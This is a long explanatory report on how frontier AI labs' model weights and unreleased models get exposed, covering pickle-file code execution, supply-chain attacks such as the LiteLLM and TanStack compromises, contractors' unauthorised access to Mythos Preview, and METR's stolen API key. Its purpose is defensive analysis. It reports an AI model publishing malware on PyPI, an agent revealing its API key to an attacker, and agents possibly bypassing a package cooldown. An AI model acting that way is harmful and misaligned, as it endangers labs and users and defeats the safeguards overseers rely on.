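Many researchers have saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Opening the file can therefore run code that its maker chose, with all the permissions of the person who opened it. If a researcher downloads an outside model to compare it with an internal one and loads both in the same job, code hidden in the outside model could read the internal weights. The outside model might work normally, so the researcher would have no reason to be suspicious.

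The models in Microsoft's storage account used pickle. Wiz points out that because the token allowed changes, an attacker could have added malicious code to all of them, and that everyone who trusted Microsoft's page and loaded the models would have run it. The error in storage permissions could therefore have led to attacks on other organisations' research environments.

Safer formats now exist. Safetensors, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, so there are no instructions to run. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use, has by default loaded only weights and a few other simple kinds of data. Users can override this, and may well do so when their old checkpoints no longer open. Some shared models also come with their own Python code, which can be harmful even if the weights are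 in a safe format.

An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may have used model files to sabotage training. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. Chinese press reports alleged that the intern had exploited a weakness in Hugging Face's software to plant destructive code in models that colleagues shared. ByteDance did not confirm this explanation. It said that reports of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and tens of millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated, and that the sabotage had not harmed its commercial products or large language models. In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

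The accusation is sabotage, so the case is not evidence that anyone took weights. But the accused was an intern with legitimate access who, if press reports are right, could run code inside colleagues' jobs by changing a file they all loaded. The same method could copy weights if the code could also send them outside the lab. A lab can make this harder by letting only a few accounts change shared models and by having each job check a file's digital signature before loading it.

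### Shared machines

GPUs are too expensive to leave idle, so when one team's job finishes, another team's usually starts on the same machine. The second job can then access anything the first leaves behind. RAND gives the example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. Nvidia, whose chips most labs used at the time, said its products didn't have the flaw.

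If a job stores weights on a machine's disk in a folder that every user can read, anyone who gets time on that machine can copy them, whatever the permissions on the central storage. Machines also keep a history of the commands people type. Oligo Security found these histories on many of the machines in the first Ray campaign and warned that attackers could use them to learn what was on the machine and find any passwords users had typed.

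At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights on dedicated machines that don't run less secure programs and that no other organisation uses. This is demanding for a research cluster, because some of those machines will stand idle while other teams wait. Wiping the local disks between jobs is less demanding and removes most of what a later user could find, but every job then has to reload the full model from central storage.

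## How do malicious software packages reach researchers, and what can they take?

Most of the libraries that can read a model's weights during a research job come from outside the lab. An attacker who adds malicious code to a popular library can reach many companies' machines without attacking any of them directly. Attackers did this repeatedly in 2026, and their code ran on staff devices at OpenAI and Mistral. Neither company reports losing weights. The malware mainly took credentials, and whether attackers can use those to reach weights depends on where the malware ran and what the credentials give access to.

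### Why research depends on so much outside code

Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm. Anyone can publish on either. A package usually depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. Someone who installs one package may run code from dozens of projects they have never heard of.

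LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. It is installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* describes one installation that brought in 77 other packages.

Researchers also tend to want the newest code. Many use nightly builds, which a project compiles automatically from its latest changes, to get a feature or fix before the official release. When another group publishes a promising method, researchers may download its repository and run it the same day, before anyone has had time to check it for problems.

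Packages are increasingly installed without anyone deciding to install them. In the case BestHub describes, a plugin for the coding tool Cursor reconnected on 24 March 2026 and automatically downloaded LiteLLM, six minutes after attackers had published a malicious version. Coding agents can also load "skills", small bundles of instructions and code for a particular task. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and only later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times.

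### How attackers get into a package

The simplest method is to publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for somebody to mistype the popular name. An attacker can also register a nonexistent package name that coding models tend to generate. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to inspect, and relies on outside security researchers to scan for malware.

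A public package can also displace a private one with the same name. In December 2022, PyTorch kept a package named torchtriton on its own index for nightly builds. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI precedence, as Sophos explains. People who installed the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December therefore got the malicious package without making any mistake.

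According to Bitdefender, the package read the folder that holds a user's keys to remote machines, the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, and environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. It sent the data out in DNS queries, the requests that computers use to look up internet addresses. Many networks let these queries through even when they block other traffic. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

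An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account doesn't need a deceptive package name, because people already trust the package. In September 2025, a fake login email fooled the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small npm packages that much JavaScript software depends on. Later that month, a worm called Shai-Hulud automated this kind of takeover by stealing publishing credentials from the developers it infected and using them to infect those developers' own packages.

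In 2026 attackers hijacked the npm account behind Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the two malicious versions installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux, and that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon also links a surge of package attacks to North Korea. Labs may therefore need to defend their dependencies against state-backed attackers as well as criminals. AI models can also carry out such attacks. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security vendor.

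Attackers can also target the build system, the automated service that turns a project's source code into a release. The package people install is then malicious even though the source code looks clean. PyPI analysed an early case in AI, the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision package. Attackers used the project's build system to put a cryptocurrency miner into official releases, and after the maintainers cleaned up, they used a leftover key to publish more malicious releases.

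Malicious editor extensions work much like malicious packages. An extension usually runs with all the user's permissions, and many update automatically. In October 2025 the GlassWorm malware spread through extensions for Visual Studio Code and similar editors. Labs can overlook this route because extensions don't appear in a project's list of dependencies.

### LiteLLM, twice in one year

The two attacks on LiteLLM are the best documented of 2026, and they show how one theft of credentials leads to another. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the first to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a software security scanner. The campaign then spread through npm and tools from the security company Checkmarx, reaching LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, on 27 March.

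LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner as part of its automated builds. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses in this setup: the build didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent keys for publishing releases. Together, these let the compromised scanner read the keys, which the attackers used to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

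Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to trigger the malware, even if no program ever used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, keys to remote machines, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the LiteLLM package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were up for "about 40 minutes". PyPI's time is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down into stages. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of victims. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack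 may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

People found the malware quickly partly because it had a bug, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer. The malware ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until they crashed the machine of an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion of the problem, and that somebody using the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned".

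The second attack began with a key that LiteLLM knew it had exposed. Jensen and Wang (2026) write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that somebody put the master key to an experimental system for AI agents in a public repository on 27 May. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked this one. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it. The agents needed a way to propose code changes, so the system held an access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on what it could do.

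The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens as well. LiteLLM normally released a new version only after approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to release more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. A two-person rule works only if it verifies that two different people are involved, and this one checked only for two accounts. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

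The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026), citing Wiz, puts the number of downloads by then at about 49,000.

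Attackers continued to target makers of AI tools in the autumn. Credential stealers turned up in packages from MemTensor in September and in a package from Tensorlake in October. In November attackers put one into Microsoft's agent-framework, which gets about 41,000 downloads a week. Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not explained how the attackers got in.

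### What happened at OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI had two incidents within about six weeks. In April 2026 it disclosed that an automated job had downloaded and run a malicious version of the Axios library. The job was part of the process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications so that Macs can verify they come from the company. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

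The second attack reached OpenAI employees' devices. In May, a group published malicious versions of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. Several reports identify the group as TeamPCP, which was also behind the March attack on LiteLLM. Paganini's *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (2026) counts 84 malicious packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware ran on two employees' devices and accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. It took "limited credential material" and, according to OpenAI, no other information or code.

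The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its applications, so the company replaced them and asked Mac users to update. It hired an outside forensics firm and reports no sign that the attackers used the credentials afterwards.

OpenAI's account is the clearest public evidence that a poisoned package can get from an employee's device into a lab's internal systems. It is also some evidence that the damage can stop there. The two employees could evidently reach repositories containing valuable secrets, but OpenAI doesn't say whether either worked on models or could have read any weights. The outcome might have been different on a researcher's device.

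In the same campaign, attackers published malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) traces the problem to a developer's device and says its infrastructure was unaffected. The npm versions failed because they tried to run a file that didn't exist, but the Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, worked on Linux whenever a program loaded it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages*, it fetched a second file called transformers.pyz, apparently named after transformers, a library that nearly every language model researcher knows. Staff at another lab who were comparing their model with Mistral's could easily have installed this version.

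### From an installed package to cloud storage

Suppose a researcher at a lab installed an evaluation tool at noon UTC on 21 October 2026, and the tool needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version. The installer would have picked the newest version, which was malicious. The rest of this example combines the malware's known behaviour with assumptions about the lab.

When installed, the package adds a small file, cook.pth, to the folder where Python keeps its packages. Python reads such files every time it starts, so the malware runs alongside every Python program on the machine. If the machine is a laptop and the lab keeps its weights on servers, there are no weights on it to take.

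Drawing on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the malware collects credentials including keys to remote machines, logins for the large cloud providers, passwords saved in the browser and tokens for AI coding tools. On a cloud machine, it also requests the machine's own credentials from the provider's metadata service. This matters a great deal for model weights because a research machine has to load models from storage, so its credentials may open that storage even when the researcher's personal ones don't.

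Stolen credentials take up only a few kilobytes, so a limit on how much data may leave the network won't stop a malicious package from sending them out. Restricting outbound traffic to a list of permitted destinations might stop it.

In the October attack, someone was trying out stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious upload. Martin reports that they checked which AI models each account could use, which fits a known crime of running AI services at a victim's expense. A stolen key to a lab's internal endpoint could let an outsider query an unreleased model, though it would not give them the weights.

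*From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes intruders who list a cloud account's permissions, machines and stored files, and who in documented cases become administrators within days. If the stolen credentials can read the model checkpoints and the storage accepts requests from outside the lab's network, the intruders may be able to download the weights directly from the cloud provider. A limit on traffic leaving the lab's clusters won't slow that download.

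Malware can reach the weights more directly if the researcher installs the tool in a job that has already loaded a model. It can then read the weights from memory without credentials, but it has to move terabytes out of the cluster, where a traffic limit does apply. The stealers in these incidents collected credentials and other small files, which are useful against any victim. In a report that Trent cites, the security company Rubrik found that stealing credentials and secrets was the main aim in about 52.5% of supply-chain incidents. An attacker who wanted a particular lab's weights could write different malware and deliver it the same way.

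### Controlling which code gets in

The basic defence is a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package a project uses. It should also contain a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. PyPI estimates from download figures that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March had no fixed version, so they took the newest one. LiteLLM's own container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, was safe in March because it used fixed versions.

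A lock file doesn't check whether code is malicious. If someone updates it while a malicious version of a package is available, the file will record that version's hash, and every colleague who installs from it will get the same malware. Researchers also have to update the file whenever they add or upgrade a package, and a new repository may not have one. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a popular shortcut, records versions but not hashes.

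Checking where a package came from can catch malware published outside the normal release process, but not malware from a release system that attackers have taken over, because a signature only proves which system made the package. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that the malicious mistralai 2.4.6 had no matching release in Mistral's repository and had bypassed the normal release process. A lab that required proof of origin could have rejected it. But LiteLLM writes that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* describes the same problem at TanStack, where the attacker's code took over the build machine partway through a legitimate release. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, the malware could reportedly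 even produce valid certificates of origin.

A lab can also run an internal mirror, its own store of outside packages, and make every machine install from it. This would have prevented the PyTorch attack if the mirror had always used PyTorch's own torchtriton, and it lets research clusters work without open internet access. But someone has to run the mirror, and if it automatically copies everything from PyPI, it will copy malware too. If it copies only approved packages, researchers have to wait for approval. A sensible compromise might be to approve popular packages automatically after a delay and have a person review the obscure ones.

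Allowlisting, which Anthropic uses on employees' devices to block unapproved programs, could stop the separate backdoor program that the malicious Axios versions installed. But a malicious Python package runs inside Python, which every researcher's machine has to allow. Allowlisting on research clusters would also take a lot of work, because researchers constantly compile new programs and each would need approval.

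### Limiting what malicious code can take

Labs can assume that some malicious packages will get through and give them less to steal. For example, they can install packages in an isolated environment that has no credentials and no internet access beyond the mirror, then pass the installed packages to the research machine. LiteLLM did something similar after March, when it began separating its tests, security scans and releases so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing keys.

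Isolation during installation works well against malware that runs immediately. Trent describes a campaign that affected 639 versions of 323 npm packages in a family of charting tools. The malware stole credentials during installation, even if the user cancelled partway through, but it would have found none in an isolated environment. The Mistral malware waited until a program loaded it, and the LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started, so both could pass through an isolated installation and run later in a research job. The job therefore needs its own limits on where it can send data and which files it can open. The drawback for researchers is a rebuild every time they add a package, which is irritating when they are trying several in an afternoon.

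Short-lived credentials limit how long attackers can use what the malware steals. If the stolen Amazon credentials had lasted an hour, many would have expired before the attackers tried them. Automatic expiry would also have disabled the master key that LiteLLM failed to revoke. However, Paganini reports that the TanStack attackers hijacked the short-lived tokens that the build system uses to publish. A program running on an infected machine can also often request a new credential when the old one expires. Researchers mostly notice this defence when it goes wrong, for example when a days-long training job loses access to its storage because nothing renewed its credential.

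These limits help little if the credentials grant too much access while they last, so giving each team's jobs a separate account is as useful here as on Ray clusters. OpenAI's incident also suggests keeping signing certificates and other secrets out of repositories that ordinary employees' devices can access.

### A three-day wait

Most of these malicious packages were available for only a few hours. A lab can take advantage of that by refusing to install any version until it has been public for some time. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and uses three days as its example. Applied to attacks with known exposure times, a three-day wait would have had these results:

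| Attack | Time available | Would a three-day wait have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | About five days | Only for the first three days |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Less than a day for each version | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | About three hours | Yes |
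| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes for the Python package; not for the container images |

LiteLLM's container image had been the safe choice in March, but in the October attack the project's pipeline also published malicious container images, under labels that included "latest" and "main-stable". They stayed up until 14:20 UTC, almost an hour longer than the Python package. A waiting period in Python's installer doesn't apply to containers, so a lab would have needed a separate rule for them.

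OpenAI's experience supports the table. After the Axios incident, it began introducing a minimum age for new packages, which it says would have prevented the TanStack download, but the two employees' devices didn't have the setting yet. A lab that enforces the wait at its mirror avoids this problem, because a machine that can only install from the mirror can't get a version that is too new, whatever its own settings are. Enforcing the wait there also matters for coding agents, because PyPI's instructions show how to skip it with a single option, and an agent trying to get a program to work may well find that option.

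Suppose a lab uses 400 outside packages and each publishes a new version once a month. That is about 13 new versions a day, so with a three-day wait, about 40 would be public but not yet available to the lab's researchers at any moment. Researchers would hardly miss most of these, but the wait is a problem when they need a specific version. For example, a researcher might report a bug in PyTorch on Monday and see a fix in Tuesday's nightly build, but be unable to install it until Friday. Installing a new repository may also fail because it requires a library released that morning.

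Security fixes need an exception to the three-day wait, because delaying them leaves known vulnerabilities open. PyPI notes that the popular dependency-update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default. A lab could also let researchers run brand-new code immediately in a sandbox with no credentials or model weights. This would cover most same-day experiments, except those that need an internal model's weights.

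A seven-day wait would also have blocked the PyTorch package, which was up for five days, but each extra day delays every other update too. The method also depends on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. If everyone waited three days, fewer victims would notice a crash like the one at FutureSearch, so detection would depend more on researchers who scan new releases, as Upwind's did in October. An attacker who knows about the wait can also write malware that does nothing for the first week.

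## What does company-wide access to an unreleased model expose?

Malware that steals credentials is especially useful against an AI lab because so many people have credentials for its unreleased models. A stolen credential lets a thief query the model, possibly with fewer filters than a customer would face, but doesn't give them the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside companies had gained this kind of access to Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Until that month, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover about 50,000 people who worked for outside vendors.

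### From a question to an answer

Employees can usually reach an unreleased model through a chat tool much like the public one, a coding tool on their own machine, or a program they write to send requests to internal endpoints. AI agents working for employees use the same endpoints.

In each case, the tool sends the endpoint some text, the name of a model and a credential, which is either a login session or an API key (a long secret string that identifies the sender). If the credential is valid for that model, the endpoint passes the text to the servers that hold the weights, which generate an answer and send it back as text. The weights stay on those servers, so query access doesn't give anyone a copy of them.

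What else a thief gets depends on the credential. An API key normally gives access to little more than the endpoint. An employee's login may also give access to any company documents the chat tool can search and to old conversations with the model, which in a coding tool can include source code and plans for the next experiment. A thief could therefore learn a lot about a lab's research without querying the model.

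An internal endpoint can also give more dangerous answers than a customer would get. Labs' public services use classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block some. Staff who study dangerous capabilities need to see what the model would say without classifiers, so a lab may exempt internal traffic. Anthropic had a setting that did this.

With enough answers, a thief can also train an imitation of the model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the model trained on them gets measurably better at risky tasks such as hacking. A simple program could collect 10,000 transcripts in two weeks at a rate of about one every two minutes. One of Anthropic's newer defences rewrites the text a model produces between the steps of a task to make it less useful for training an imitation.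 In July 2026 this defence covered only Fable 5, so answers from an internal model may be better training material than answers from the public one.

### Why labs let so many people in

Labs have good reasons to give employees wide access. Planned tests cover only the failures someone anticipated, and hundreds of employees doing ordinary work will find others before customers do. The best model also makes staff more productive. According to The Next Web, Claude writes a large majority of Anthropic's production code, and the company says its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. A lab that limited its best model to a small team would lose part of this gain in productivity.

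Security teams also benefit from access. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. If attackers will soon have models of similar ability, a lab that keeps its newest model from its security team loses time it could have used to prepare.

Labs also train models on human feedback, which people give by talking to a model and rating or correcting its answers. This takes far more workers than a lab employs, so outside companies called data-labelling vendors supply them. Both of Anthropic's incidents happened on the platforms these workers use.

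### The contractors' key

A few contractors at data-labelling vendors found a flaw in a data collection platform and used it to obtain an API key. With the key they could query several Anthropic models unrelated to their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological answers.

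Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data or broke into the company's core networks. According to ai.rud.is, the requests went through the vendor environment instead of Anthropic's production API.

The ninety-minute response was fast, but Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently raised no alarm in the several weeks before it. Anthropic has reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons and would worry most about distillation. The number of requests they made would help to settle how serious that concern is, but neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports it.

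### Were these the users in the April press reports?

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group met in a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased models. Its members guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, apparently with help from an employee of an Anthropic contractor. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly said they were only curious.

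The group's story resembles the contractor case in Anthropic's August risk report. Both involve Mythos Preview, a contractor and a vendor's environment, and both came to light in April. Bloomberg's article appeared exactly two weeks after the announcement, which matches how long Mythos Preview was available through the contractors' route. The outside tip could also have been a journalist's request for comment. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security says in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name", which would work with a key valid for several models.

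Some details match less well. The risk report describes several contractors and a flaw in a platform, while the press described a chat group, a guessed address and one insider. Fortune (2026) traces the guess to information leaked from Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training. Two days after Bloomberg's article, Fortune also wrote that the group reportedly still had access, which is hard to reconcile with containment in 90 minutes unless Fortune was repeating older information.

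The two stories probably describe one incident, or two groups using the same route, but neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web's August article connects them. If these were separate incidents, Anthropic's vendors let unauthorised users reach the same restricted model twice within about a month.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The larger of Anthropic's two incidents began in May 2025, when the company released its first models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. This happened without a break-in, because the traffic carried a setting intended only for internal use that turned off the blocking. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer saw a warning.

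About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic now thinks many vendors' checks would have missed even the less capable attackers it worries about. It adds that such an attacker could probably have been hired for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

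To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the workers had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also argues that most conversations were too short to help much with building a weapon.

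The review is reassuring about ordinary workers but less so about the applicant in Anthropic's footnote. These figures imply that there were about 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30. If five had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all five. Mowshowitz also doubts the argument from short conversations, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

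Anthropic's February risk report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the biological risk at that time from very low to low, and its main worry is that it may have other gaps like this one. "Internal use" had come to include tens of thousands of people Anthropic had never vetted, and a lab that trusts traffic because of where it comes from can easily repeat this mistake.

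### Outside evaluators

Labs also give unreleased models to organisations that test them for dangerous abilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts this access by depth. Evaluators with black-box access can only send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal values, and white-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data. The framework comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, which held three workshops with evaluators, labs and security specialists and had funding from Google.

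RUSI's access and risk matrix rates the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access, from sending simple queries to accessing the computing infrastructure. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts its purpose. A lab can use the matrix to match its controls to what an evaluator can do. For example, an evaluator with black-box access holds no weight files but can still lose an API key or a database of answers.

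METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lost an API key in 2026 and nearly lost private model outputs too. METR (2026) writes that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. An AI model had largely written the application, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, probably by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI, and asked one of the agents for its API key, which the agent revealed. The attacker also added a key of their own to the server so they could get back in.

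Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of queries. METR didn't notice because it often runs very large experiments and is used to seeing odd errors from the models' endpoints. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR had no rising bill to notice and no way to set a spending limit. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, $600,000 buys 24 billion tokens, enough for 240,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each. That is 24 times the number in Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack. There is no sign that this attacker was distilling anything, but an attacker could have done so without the traffic looking unusual for METR.

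The stolen key worked only for public models. METR has stricter barriers around keys that give access to non-public models, hidden reasoning, or models without their usual safeguards, and this researcher had no access to those keys. The barriers limited the damage even though the researcher's server was almost unprotected.

In May, METR heard that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws. At about the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished results, and its database accidentally included sensitive outputs from private models or their hidden reasoning. METR shut down nearly all its public services after the warning, but restored the viewer's query service a few days later without noticing the bug,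 which an independent security researcher eventually reported. The attackers had probed the service in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

### What each control would have changed

The table shows how six common controls on query access apply to the contractors' key, the missing biological filters and METR's stolen key.

| Control | Contractors' key | Missing filters | METR's stolen key |
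|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts and separate keys | Easier to trace, but not prevented | No change, since the workers had permission | A sudden rise under one researcher's name would have stood out |
| Keys tied to a device or network | Harder to use outside the vendor's systems | No change | Useless on the attacker's own machines |
| Access by project | Mythos Preview out of reach, unless the project needed it | Fewer people with open-ended chat | Already in place, and it protected non-public models |
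| Usage limits | Unclear without the number of requests | Little change | Theft stopped much sooner |
| Logs that someone checks | Possibly found before the outside tip | Found earlier, if the system had recorded flags | Found earlier |
| The same filters as outside | Dangerous biological answers mostly blocked | Gap closed | Little change, since the models were public |

Named accounts matter more than the table suggests, because the other controls often depend on them. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that the group in the April press coverage exploited shared contractor accounts and API keys. When twenty people share an account, the lab can't tell which of them is behaving strangely, and it can't shut out one person without shutting out the other nineteen.

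An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it. A lab can tie the key to a device by giving each approved machine a second secret, stored in a chip from which it can't be extracted. The endpoint then rejects requests without proof that they come from such a machine. A simpler option is to accept the key only from certain network addresses. Neither measure would have fully protected METR, because the attacker had a way back into the researcher's server and could have sent requests from there. Anthropic already requires authorised devices and hardware security keys, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. But ai.rud.is lists these measures among the protections for weights, and they may well not cover a vendor's platform.

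Granting access by project most directly addresses the problem with the contractors' key, since a key for one labelling task doesn't need to work with several models. If Fry's description is right, the endpoint checked whether the key was valid but not whether its holder should be using Mythos Preview. A lab can fix this by limiting each key to a short list of models and having it expire when the project ends. Hurel and colleagues likewise recommend giving outside evaluators the least access that will do the job, for a limited time.

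Usage limits stop some thefts better than others. METR's attacker spent nearly $29,000 a day on average, which even a generous cap on one researcher's key would have stopped. The 133 million exchanges without filters average about eight per person per day, which is ordinary use that a cap would be unlikely to catch. A limit also has to allow legitimate experiments, some of which send a model millions of requests. METR has since added spending alerts where developers' systems allow them.

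Logs are useful only if a person or program reads them. Anthropic has caught several attackers using stolen customer accounts or keys only by comparing many requests over time, because each request looked harmless alone. For this reason, it wants to keep transcripts from its most capable models for 30 days. The same approach should work on internal traffic, though it means storing employees' conversations with the model. METR had to remove false alarms before its monitoring was very useful.

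Using the same filters internally as externally would have reduced the biological risk the most, but red-teamers and some researchers have to see dangerous answers to do their jobs. For them, a lab can let the classifier run and record its warnings without blocking anything. Anthropic's setting turned off both blocking and recording. With separate settings, the company would have had eleven months of warnings to review, even if it had made the same mistake about blocking.

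Since August 2026 Anthropic has also asked organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep API keys out of the model's working environment. A separate program holds the key and adds it to each outgoing request. The agent never has the key, so it can't reveal it to an attacker.

### How wide should access be?

A lab can release a model internally in stages. Anthropic deployed Model 2 in a few parts of the company with better controls before using it more widely. This reduces early testing, but it lets the lab find problems while fewer people can use the model and fewer credentials would expose it if stolen. According to Mowshowitz, the review before internal deployment is much shorter than a full one and relies mostly on evidence from older versions of the model, so the limited first stage has to catch some of the problems a full review would.

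The case for wide access is strongest for a model that customers will have in a few weeks. An outsider who steals an employee's key gets the model only slightly early, while staff who use it every day may find faults that would otherwise reach the public. The case is weaker for a version without safeguards, because only a few teams need one and a would-be weapon maker would want its answers. A model like Model 2 falls somewhere between, because the lab gets most of the model's value from wide internal use, but outsiders have no legitimate way to reach it.

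Company-wide access creates a risk of staff mistakes as well as theft. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. A sensible default would be to give every employee the filtered version of a new model, since most engineers would never need the unfiltered one. Those who do could request access to it with a stated purpose and an end date.

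Tighter limits on outside workers would disrupt work even less. Someone who rates answers for a vendor usually needs one model, through one tool, for one task, and could still do the job if their account allowed nothing else.

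## What changes when AI agents work inside the research environment?

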